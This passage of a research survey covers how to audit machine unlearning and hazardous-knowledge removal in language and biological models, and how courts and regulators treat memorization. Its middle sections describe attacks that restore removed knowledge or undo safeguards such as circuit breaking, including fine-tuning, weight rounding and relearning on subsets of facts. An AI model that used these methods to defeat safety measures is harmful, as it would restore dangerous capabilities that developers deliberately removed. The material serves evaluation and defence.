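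Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, published a way to test such guarantees in July. The auditor runs the developer's whole procedure many times:

1. Set aside several batches of data as candidates for deletion.
2. Choose half of them at random, train a model on these and the retain set, then unlearn the chosen batches. The other candidate batches never enter training.
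3. Examine only the unlearned model, and guess which candidates it trained on and then forgot. The auditor can abstain on uncertain batches.
4. Repeat with new random choices, and compare the share of correct guesses with the 50% expected from chance.

The guesses rely on extra calibration runs, which show how models typically score a batch in each case, much as in LiRA. If the guesses are right too often, ε must be larger than the developer says.

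Suppose there are two candidate batches and the auditor has to say which one the model forgot. Whichever it was, the unlearned model's probabilities are within a factor of e^ε of the retrained model's, so the two cases are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. An auditor who is right with probability p has therefore shown that

ε ≥ ½ × ln(p / (1 − p))

If p is 90%, ε is at least 1.1. Allowing for sampling error lowers this bound somewhat.

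On CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled images, the methods produced very different bounds. These are the results for randomly chosen forget sets:

| Method | Guarantee | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping: noisy steps with limited weights, then retain-set training | Yes | About 0 |
| Retain-set training alone | No | 81.5 |
| Gradient ascent, then retain-set training | No | 79.5 |
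| A correction based on the curvature of the loss | Only for convex losses | 142.5 |

A second certified method, rewind-to-delete, also had small bounds. An ε of 80 gives practically no protection, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 10^34. The curvature method had the highest bound because its proof doesn't apply to the network it was used on.

The contrast between the groups is partly due to the audit's design. For the uncertified methods, the auditor made guesses on 4,500 single images. For model clipping, the auditor had only six batches of 750 images and 100 evaluation runs. By the audit's formula, even perfect guesses in that setting could have shown only that ε was above about 3.2. The tested guarantees ranged up to an ε of 100,000, so the audit could not have refuted the weaker ones. The bound near 0 does show that the guesses were no better than chance.

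As with canary audits, a low bound on ε does not prove that the record no longer affects the model. Gradient ascent does not guarantee deletion, yet its bound on a collection of Shakespeare's text was only 0.17. Converting guesses to ε is also valid only when δ is zero, but the certified methods allow a small positive δ.

This kind of audit is practical only for small models. The model-clipping test takes about 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning, including calibration. It also can't show that the developer applied the unlearning procedure to a particular patient's record, because it tests only the procedure.

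### Proving a deletion without revealing it

A patient who requests deletion may want proof that the hospital complied. They may also want nobody to learn that the hospital ever had the record, especially if the model was trained only on people with one disease. These aims conflict because a sign that the model has treated a record specially is also a sign that the record was once in the training data.

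Even after exact retraining, someone who has both the old and new models can find signs of which records were deleted. Gulati and Wunder could separate deleted records from retained ones with an AUC above 0.99, either by comparing the two models' losses or by using a related method that also examines the weights. They estimate that if one record is deleted for every 100 retained, between 37% and 79% of the records flagged this way would actually be deleted ones. An authorized auditor can use this comparison to check a deletion, but an employee who kept the old model could also use it to find out who requested one.

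Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose comparing the original model with the unlearned one to give the user evidence of deletion. The provider computes how far the average log probability of each answer fell between the two models. The deletion counts as auditable if this gap separates the deleted data from the retained data. None of the eleven unlearning methods tested in the paper did well on all four criteria: auditability, leakage, forgetting and performance on retained data.

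In the first of two added steps, they train the unlearned model further until the average gap for deleted answers reaches a margin of 6, which makes each token about 400 times less probable than before. This gives the provider clear evidence but increases leakage. An outsider's ability to spot the deleted data, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 0.5 is perfect, rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for one method and from 0.10 to 0.30 for another.

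The second step hides the gap from users. The original model generates each answer, and the provider checks it against the unlearned model. If the gap is too large, the provider rejects the answer and has the original model generate another without the rejected words. This brought the outsider's advantage to between 0.11 and 0.15 for all eleven methods. Performance on retained data improved on average for the invented authors in TOFU. For news articles, it fell from 0.569 to 0.380 because the provider also rejected correct answers about retained articles.

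This arrangement is better described as an output filter than as unlearning, because the original model stays in use with whatever it memorized about the patient. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtained the weights could exploit the gap to recover the deleted data, so their method is unsafe for models with public weights. The gap is also weak evidence of deletion, because the provider trains the model to produce it. A large gap shows that the provider did something to those records, but a model retrained without them might have a much smaller one.

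The user still has to trust the provider's measurements. Maini and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in some situations nobody can verify unlearning from the model, even with a complete record of how its weights changed during training. In those cases, a patient's best evidence is an independent check of the data and code the hospital used to retrain, and confirmation that the retrained model is the one in use.

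## Checking whether hazardous knowledge was removed or can be worked out

A developer who deletes a patient's record wants the model to behave as if it had never trained on that record. Keeping a model from helping someone make a poison is harder, because the harm is the same whether the model memorized the instructions or derived them from chemistry textbooks. Tests of hazardous knowledge usually measure the share of questions a model gets right, which doesn't show whether it memorized the answers or worked them out.

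### Four sources of a correct answer

The most common test is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to measure both dangerous knowledge and attempts to unlearn it. According to *ICCU* (2026), it has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Specialists wrote the biology questions as stand-ins, covering knowledge that is close to dangerous topics but not dangerous itself.

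Suppose a question asks how long a certain toxin stays active at room temperature. The options are "one hour", "one day", "about three weeks if it is kept dry and dark" and "ten years". A model might correctly choose three weeks for any of these reasons:

- It memorized the question and its answer from a copy of the test.
- It recalled the fact from a paper in its training data.
- It worked out the answer from what it knows about similar molecules.
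- It chose the longest and most careful option, because test writers often phrase correct answers that way.

Much of a model's score on a multiple-choice test can come from eliminating wrong options, but only recall and reasoning would help somebody who wants to use the toxin. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three open models that were given the answer options but not the question got between 50% and 55% right.

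If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate g, its score is k + (1 − k) × g. Rearranged, this gives

k = (score − g) / (1 − g)

A score of 52.8% means that the model knows 37% of the answers if it guesses the rest at random, but only 13% if it guesses the rest by answer length.

O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. They dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 "robust" questions. They also made a cloze version, in which the prompt gives the question without the options. The software computes the probability the model assigns to each option, adjusts it for length, and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. The model then can't compare options, but 197 questions, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, don't work in this format.

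Models can still use elimination on some questions in the robust set. Calculations from the published scores show that the three models answer between 27% and 34% of those questions correctly without seeing them. The selection may also have discarded good questions, because a model that knows biology can sometimes recognize the only true statement among four.

### Looking for memorized test questions

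WMDP has been public since March 2024, so newer models may have trained on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes several levels of such contamination, from exact copies and paraphrases of a question to descriptions and public discussion of the test. Training on similar questions can also raise a model's score. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a model that may have to reason through a fourth mathematics problem after seeing three of the same type, but may complete the next one from a learned pattern after seeing 10,000.

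An auditor can start by searching the web for the test questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a check that flags a question only if a web page contains the question or a close copy, not if the page merely states the relevant fact. This distinction is useful because a model could have memorized a test item from a page that contains the question, but could have learned biology from a page that states the fact. Finding either kind of page doesn't show that the developer trained on it.

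Another check gives the model only the start of a question. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supplies the first 60% and measures how closely the model reproduces the rest and how often it still gives the right answer. *KMMMU* (2026) gave three frontier models the first 35% of long Korean exam questions and found no strong evidence that the models had memorized the questions, even when the prompt named the exam and the year. As in other extraction tests, a failure is weak evidence against memorization, since a model may have memorized the answer without being able to reproduce the question. A chat model may also refuse to continue a question about a dangerous topic.

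Paraphrasing a question should lower a model's score if the model relies on the original wording, but have little effect if it has learned the fact. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested this on six models with 100 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% after paraphrasing, and to 54.5% when the question described its subject indirectly. These results are weak because one model's score on 100 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points, and GPT-4o's score rose by nearly nine points after paraphrasing. Indirect descriptions also make a question harder for a model that has memorized nothing.

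The same study hid one word in each question, and the models restored it 47% of the time on average. Reddy M and Karmakar compare this with the 0.002% chance of picking the right word at random, but grammar and context make many words easy to guess. A fair baseline would be how often the same models restore words in new, unpublished questions.

As with other benchmarks, the best way to check whether a model memorized test items is to compare its scores on the published questions with its scores on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. But writing new questions about hazardous subjects requires specialists and can be expensive. The WMDP datasets and evaluations cost more than $200,000 to make.

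A model can answer a new question by recalling a fact it memorized. To find out how much a model's answers depend on documents about a topic, an auditor needs to compare it with a similar model trained without those documents.

### Models trained without the topic

*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to this comparison. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about weapons-related biology. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two technical terms from a list of 6,178, which was about 8% of documents in the main training stage and 9% in the final stage. Their weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier restored harmless documents, so only 5% were removed.

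The percentages of correct answers on the WMDP biology questions were:

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 answerable from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The 868 robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| The 1,076 cloze questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

On the cloze questions, both filtered models' scores are indistinguishable from the 25% expected by chance. Their scores on the full multiple-choice test seem to suggest that they kept a lot of hazardous knowledge, but those scores are below the 46% that anyone can get by choosing the longest option.

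The results on the robust questions are harder to interpret. Both filtered models score about six standard errors above chance, so luck can't explain the result. They may be reasoning from general biology, recalling passages that the filter missed, or using clues that remain in the options. Clues in the options are a likely explanation, since the advantage disappears in the cloze version. But the cloze format is harder for the unfiltered model too, so it could hide a small amount of real knowledge.

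O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models did worse only because filtering had left them with less practice at multiple-choice tests. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model and a filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any with the listed terms. Both models improved by about two percentage points on the robust questions, so the gap stayed at nearly ten points. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge.

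This design resembles counterfactual memorization, but it removes a whole topic instead of one item. Only one model was trained with each filter, but four models with different filters all scored between 34% and 37% on the robust questions, well below the unfiltered model. The gap measures what the removed documents contributed together, but it doesn't show whether the unfiltered model memorized individual papers or learned patterns found across thousands of them.

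*Bergson* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly about the missing topic, and estimated how much each token helped on the robust questions. Removing tokens based on these estimates raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random removal, so the useful information was concentrated in part of the text.

An audit that repeats this experiment with newer web data should search separately for copies of the WMDP questions. A filter based on biological terms will also remove many of those copies, so the gap would reflect memorized test items as well as knowledge.

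### How long the gap lasted

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to teach it the missing topic. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers think an attacker would find it harder to assemble suitable data than to get the computing power.

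Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a better way to detect hidden knowledge. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, models with "circuit breaking", a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, quickly regained their biology scores, while models trained on filtered data did not improve. Since the articles didn't help the filtered models on the test, the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along.

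Two other results show that multiple-choice scores can mislead. When O'Brien and colleagues optimized changes to the filtered models' internal activity, multiple-choice scores rose but cloze scores didn't. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect the models had become better at exploiting patterns in the test.

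Researchers disagree about what slow relearning proves. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to change some of a model's weights without changing any of its outputs. After this change, the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model relearned the topic more slowly than the strongly filtered one, although it knew exactly as much as before. *DETER* (2026) deliberately makes models slow to relearn by using the hazardous text during pretraining instead of leaving it out. The speed of relearning is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows, even if it matters for security.

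### Recovering some facts by training on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that depends less on speed. It checks whether training on some of the removed facts brings back others that the attacker never supplied:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
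2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Randomly divide the facts into a training set, T, and a test set, V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
5. Test it on V.

Suppose an unlearning method is used to remove the founding years of two unrelated organizations from a model. Teaching the model the first year again gives it no information about the second. If it then also gives the second year correctly, that year must still have been in its weights, and the method had only hidden it.

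In the main experiments, T had 628 facts and V had 157. Deeb and Roger measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after training on T / accuracy of the original model on V after the same training

The tests covered three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and another trained the model on wrong answers. The third, RMU, disrupted the model's internal activity when it processed hazardous text. Settings that reduced accuracy on other material by more than 5% were excluded. For facts learned in pretraining, including a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods. The unlearning used plain text and the test used multiple-choice questions, so the result isn't limited to one format.

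The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores would lower the recovery rate to 81%. Without this correction, a model that had forgotten everything would still have a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%.

Training on T could also teach the model how to take the test. With WMDP, it might learn to choose the longest option. Feng and colleagues raised this objection to other attacks on unlearning, and the best answer is to run the same attack on a model that never knew the facts. Deeb and Roger did this with invented birthdays. They trained a model on some of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, which it had never seen, so the attack taught it little. They had no such model for WMDP, but the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models could now serve as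 one. The objection applies less to the questions about historical years, where every option is a year, and the unlearned models recovered most of those facts too.

The researchers got a different result when they taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning before applying unlearning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. A developer who tests an unlearning method on invented facts, such as those in the TOFU benchmark, may therefore overestimate how well it removes knowledge from pretraining.

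A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact separately, training the model on some of them might not bring back the rest. To see whether the test could detect well-hidden facts, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The facts had to remain in the first half, but accuracy fell to 35%. Training on some of the birthdays brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. The test doesn't work for skills such as programming, since nobody can divide a skill into parts that reveal nothing about one another.

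Compression can also reveal hidden knowledge, with less doubt about whether the test itself taught the model the answers. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when the model's weights are rounded to four bits each, a common way to save memory. Rounding adds no facts about biology, so any answers that return were already in the model.

Many researchers still use simpler tests. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) measures forgetting by the drop in WMDP accuracy on two small models. Accuracy could drop because the unlearning method removed the knowledge, hid it, or damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

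### Inferring a fact that no document states

Even a perfect filter removes only what documents say explicitly. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could infer a withheld fact from scattered evidence. They gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of each one's distance and direction from other cities. One statement was that City 50337 is about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney.

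If only its distance from Sydney is known, the hidden city could be anywhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance leaves two possible places, and a third usually leaves one. No training example named the hidden city, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from it, so the models couldn't just pick a close neighbour. They still named the correct city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. If they had learned only which five cities were involved, they would have been right about 20% of the time. They could also answer questions about the hidden city's country and its food.

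Another task shows why tests of single documents would miss this kind of learning. The researchers trained models on individual coin flips, then tested whether the models could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The researchers could identify the coin from the probabilities the models gave to each answer for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Removing any one flip would have made almost no difference, so this is generalization under the single-item definition.

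The training data were much more helpful than ordinary web text, with about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. The models also did poorly on some harder tasks. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous facts this way. That is limited reassurance now, because GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given, and current models are far more capable.

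An auditor should check whether a fact was in the training data before concluding that a model inferred it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data, and that unwanted passages often occur inside otherwise harmless documents. They therefore filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a search finds the fact in a footnote of a harmless document, the model may have only recalled it, not inferred it.

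### Filtering in biological models

Some AI models process genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Developers often train them without sequences from viruses that could infect people, hoping the models will be of little use for designing dangerous viruses. Whether this works depends on how much a model can learn about the missing viruses from other sequences.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, studied Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. Evo 2's ordinary outputs showed little knowledge of the effects of mutations in human viruses. The researchers then fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity, using laboratory measurements as examples. The formula predicted mutation effects and virulence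 about as well as the researchers could with a model trained on unfiltered data.

Evo 2 may have learned general features of genes that also apply to viruses, so this result doesn't mean that it memorized excluded viruses. Some of the information also came from the measurements used to fit the formula, and the virulence data had only 369 records. Fitting the same kind of formula to simple features of the sequences, such as the frequency of each letter, would help show how much Evo 2 contributed.

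Fine-tuning on related viruses also restored some of the missing ability. The ability transferred easily to a withheld species from its close relatives, but much less well from more distant ones. Close relatives seem to act like near-copies in text, so filtering out one species while leaving similar ones may achieve little.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues published a more controlled study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, in October 2026. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data, so the unfiltered models show what the filtered ones would otherwise have learned. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and had little effect on other proteins. The difference grew with model size, as Rathi and Radford had found for text.

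The study also gives a rough estimate of how much the models learned about viruses from non-viral data. One task was to predict the effects of mutations. On viral proteins, the unfiltered model's correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest size to the largest. The filtered model's rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model gained 99% as much as the unfiltered one. Making the filtered model larger therefore improved its predictions about viral proteins even though it had not trained on any viruses, but it missed most of the unfiltered model's gain.

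Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families. They find this encouraging for controls on access to data, since the models didn't readily learn about one family from others.

Each model and filter had only one training run, and all the models had the same design. The tasks measure how well a model predicts features of proteins, and nobody has established how performance on these tasks relates to the ability to cause harm.

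### Why memorization and capability need separate tests

A model can use a hazardous fact it never memorized if someone supplies that fact. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 further biology questions, each based on a scientific abstract, and tested their models with and without the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A model that can search the web may find such a text itself, so a low score without search tools doesn't show what the model can do with them. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the text.

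If a developer proves that no paper in the training data contained a particular fact, the model can't have memorized the fact from a paper, but a model that reasons well might still derive it from general science. Filtering is therefore more convincing evidence that a model can't supply an obscure measurement than that it can't supply something a good chemistry student could calculate.

Memorization doesn't establish capability either. A model might recite a paper on a laboratory method, or answer a multiple-choice question correctly, and still be unable to tell a user why an experiment failed. O'Brien and colleagues say that WMDP doesn't measure the ability to carry out biological attacks, which may also depend on skills such as interpreting images and using tools.

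Some safety evaluations therefore include practical problems. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) tested whether 18 models could find errors in laboratory protocols, and tested their hazardous knowledge separately. Wei and colleagues report that OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, have included long-form questions, virology troubleshooting with images, and tests of practical know-how that is rarely written down. These tests are closer to real use than WMDP, but a model can also memorize a published protocol and its correction. Shanghai AI Lab's knowledge test covers recall, reasoning and the tendency to refuse, so you can't tell from its overall rating which of these a model lacks.

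An evaluator can separate recall from reasoning by planting new errors in unpublished protocols and testing whether two models find them, an unfiltered model and one trained without the topic. If both models find the errors, general scientific knowledge is probably enough, and removing more papers won't help much. If only the unfiltered model finds them, the removed papers contributed to the ability. The evaluator should then repeat the test with the relevant papers in the prompt, because a user could supply them too.

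## Using the results in data-protection audits and in court

Memorization tests matter in law when a case depends on what a trained model contains or can disclose. In European data-protection law, they help decide whether the model holds personal data and whether somebody can demand erasure. In copyright law, they can help decide whether the model contains a copy of a work. Other claims don't depend on memorization; for example, a developer who copied a hospital's letters into a training set without permission may have broken the law even if the model memorized none of them.

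The burden of proof also differs between copyright and data-protection cases. A songwriter who sues a developer generally has to prove copying, so the main risk in the songwriter's evidence is false positives. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organization responsible for the data has to show that it complies, so a developer that calls its model anonymous has to worry more about tests that miss memorized data.

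### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR covers information about identifiable people and doesn't apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed trained models in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous. Regulators have to decide case by case, and a model qualifies only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data:

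- the likelihood that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that somebody could obtain the data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get personal data out of a model, taking into account what those means cost and what extra information an attacker may have. A model that anyone can download may therefore need stricter tests than one that only a hospital's staff can use. A model built to give out personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

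An average leakage rate doesn't show whether every person's data is protected. Suppose a hospital tests 3,000 of its 300,000 patients and extracts nothing. At 95% confidence, up to 0.1% of patients, or 300 people, could still have extractable details. The European Data Protection Board doesn't give a number for an "insignificant" likelihood of extraction, and it warns that passing a test against a known attack is evidence only of resistance to that attack. Even without extracting anything, a regulator can find that the developer failed its duty of accountability if the documentation doesn't let the regulator confirm that the protective measures worked.

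The board also mentions personal data that is inaccurate because a model inferred it statistically. Data-protection law may therefore still apply when a chatbot states a patient's diagnosis, even if it is shown to have guessed.

### The Hamburg authority's opposite view

Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information had concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models store no personal data. The paper bases this on how models process text. A tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model learns only how such fragments tend to follow one another. EU judges have treated exam answers and vehicle numbers as personal data because these point to a particular person, but in the Hamburg authority's view, neither a fragment nor a statistical relationship between fragments does. Denmark's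 regulator had made a similar argument in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

Hamburg's data-protection authority doubts that extracting training data from a model proves the model stores it. The output may match the training data by coincidence, extraction attacks take expertise and may be illegal, and checking a match requires access to the training data.

The argument from fragments is weak, because a text file also consists of characters that mean nothing separately. The test is whether somebody can recover the right ones in the right order. The EDPB likewise accepts that encoded information can still relate to a person. The point about coincidence is sound, and is why controls are used. Whether extraction takes too much effort depends on the model. Luo and colleagues obtained almost no contact details that their prompts hadn't given away, while the medical model that Ronaghi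 and colleagues tested copied from patients' notes when given appointment details. A patient can also check a phone number without seeing the training data.

Other German regulators have put more weight on outputs. In October 2024, Baden-Württemberg's authority said that providers must assess whether a system's output could reveal personal data to third parties, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word, and opened a public consultation on the problem.

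In *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), the law firm VISCHER takes the middle position that whether a language model holds personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output. On this view, a hospital's model could hold personal data when a receptionist who knows the appointment details uses it, but not when a stranger does. An auditor would then have to test the model with the information that each group of users has.

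### Erasing a person from a trained model

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand, under certain conditions, that an organization erase their data. The Hamburg authority applies this right to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model itself. On this view, a patient could require a hospital to address a chatbot's harmful answer, but not to retrain the model. The authority also thinks that a developer's unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

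According to the EDPB, if a developer processed personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the training set or, where that isn't possible, the whole set or the model itself. The order has to be proportionate, given the risk, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible. The regulator can consider whether retraining could fix the problem, so an erasure request doesn't automatically mean retraining. A company that deploys somebody else's non-anonymous model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. If a model really is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its later operation, even if the training was unlawful.

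Output filters make it harder to obtain personal data through queries, but they can't make a downloadable model anonymous because they don't change what somebody with the weights could extract. As an optional safeguard, the EDPB suggests letting people report memorized data along with the prompts that reveal it, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and try unlearning. For a record that entered only during fine-tuning, exact retraining is safer than approximate unlearning, since none of the approximate methods that Gulati and Wunder audited passed.

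Erasing a training record may not help if the model made up the information. *Generative AI and data protection* describes a complaint that the privacy group noyb filed in Austria in April 2024. ChatGPT had given incorrect information about a person, and OpenAI neither corrected it nor answered a request to explain what data it had processed. The false statement may never have been in the training data, so a search of those data could find nothing while the chatbot kept repeating the error.

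### Lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

Two courts ruled within a week of each other on whether a model contains copies of its training data.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Regional Court of Munich I, 11 November 2025 | High Court in London, 4 November 2025 |
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
| Evidence of copies in the model | Outputs from simple prompts, compared with the lyrics | None offered, because Getty argued that it needed none |
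| Ruling | The models contain reproductions of the lyrics | The model's weights neither are nor store an infringing copy |
| Appeal | Still pending on 31 July 2026 | Due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026 |

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, gave OpenAI's models prompts such as a request for the chorus of the pop song "Atemlos". The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that comparing the answers with the lyrics was enough to convince the court that the models had memorized them. The court didn't think it needed to know how memorization works. According to *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, by the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics exist only as probabilities spread over many parameters, because the models can reproduce them in recognizable form.

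OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining. The court rejected this defense because memorized lyrics stay in the model and are not used for further analysis, as Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to a summary by HLC.

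The outputs were good evidence that the models had memorized the lyrics, because a prompt that asks for a chorus by the song's title gives the model almost nothing to copy, and several lines of lyrics are hard to guess. GEMA could easily have strengthened the evidence by also requesting lyrics released after the models were trained. The outputs can't show which website OpenAI took the lyrics from, but that doesn't affect whether the models contain them.

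During its trial against Stability AI, Getty withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported or distributed an "infringing copy", meaning the model. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, explains that Getty argued the model qualified because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty didn't try to show that the weights contained its photographs. The judge rejected Getty's argument, holding that an infringing copy must be a copy. She found that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes.

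The two courts therefore disagree less about the facts of memorization than their conclusions suggest. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Adde (2026) describes the London finding as based on the evidence at that trial. The finding doesn't show that image generators never memorize photographs, and earlier experiments found that they sometimes do, so a photographer who could extract a particular picture would have a different case.

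In December 2025 the High Court allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the appeal hearing. If Getty wins on the ground that the model need not contain a copy of the work, memorization tests will matter less to this kind of claim. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects that a win might affect only the downloadable version of the model, because the web version runs on servers outside the UK.

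Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the Munich court misunderstood machine learning and was wrong to call memorization reproduction. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the ruling more favourably, as letting the mining exception cover training as long as the model doesn't memorize the works. If higher courts adopt that reading, the legality of training could depend on a test whose result changes with the prompt, the threshold and the number of attempts.

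### Where an output came from

The Munich court faced that problem on 31 July 2026, when it ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno. That ruling isn't final either. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, lists six songs in dispute, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development.

Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the outputs. According to Conventus Law, the court replied that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer a model, because the input and the probabilities stay the same. After also ruling out chance, it accepted one matching output per song as sufficient. It refused to commission an expert opinion because Suno hadn't engaged with the studies in evidence or offered another explanation.

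The court was right that repeating a prompt doesn't give the model the answer, but it raises the chance of a coincidental match. Suppose a generator that never trained on a song has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing something that listeners would take for its melody. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one match is about 39%. A single match is therefore more convincing when the melody is distinctive and few attempts failed. Running the same prompts for comparable new songs would help estimate the chance of a coincidental match.

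Text in a model's output can also come from outside the model. In a case that the Hungarian news publisher Like Company brought against Google, the chatbot Gemini could search the web while answering. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training. He presumed that the chatbot had used the articles to answer users. The court received this advice in November and summarizes it in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The opinion is only advice, but the distinction between training on an article and retrieving it is essential in an audit, because a perfect copy of an article is no evidence of memorization if web search is on.

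In the United States, extraction evidence has mattered mainly for deciding whether a model harms the market for a work. In Kadrey v. Meta, a lawsuit by book authors, the court found little proof that Meta's models reproduced the authors' text, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). The court didn't examine whether the weights were copies. Successful extraction wouldn't settle the question of market harm, since a reader is unlikely to replace a novel with fragments that cost more to extract than the book costs to buy. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper reports that prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite the disputed figures based on five-word matches, so lawyers have good reason to ask for controls before filing.

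### The argument that models are not databases

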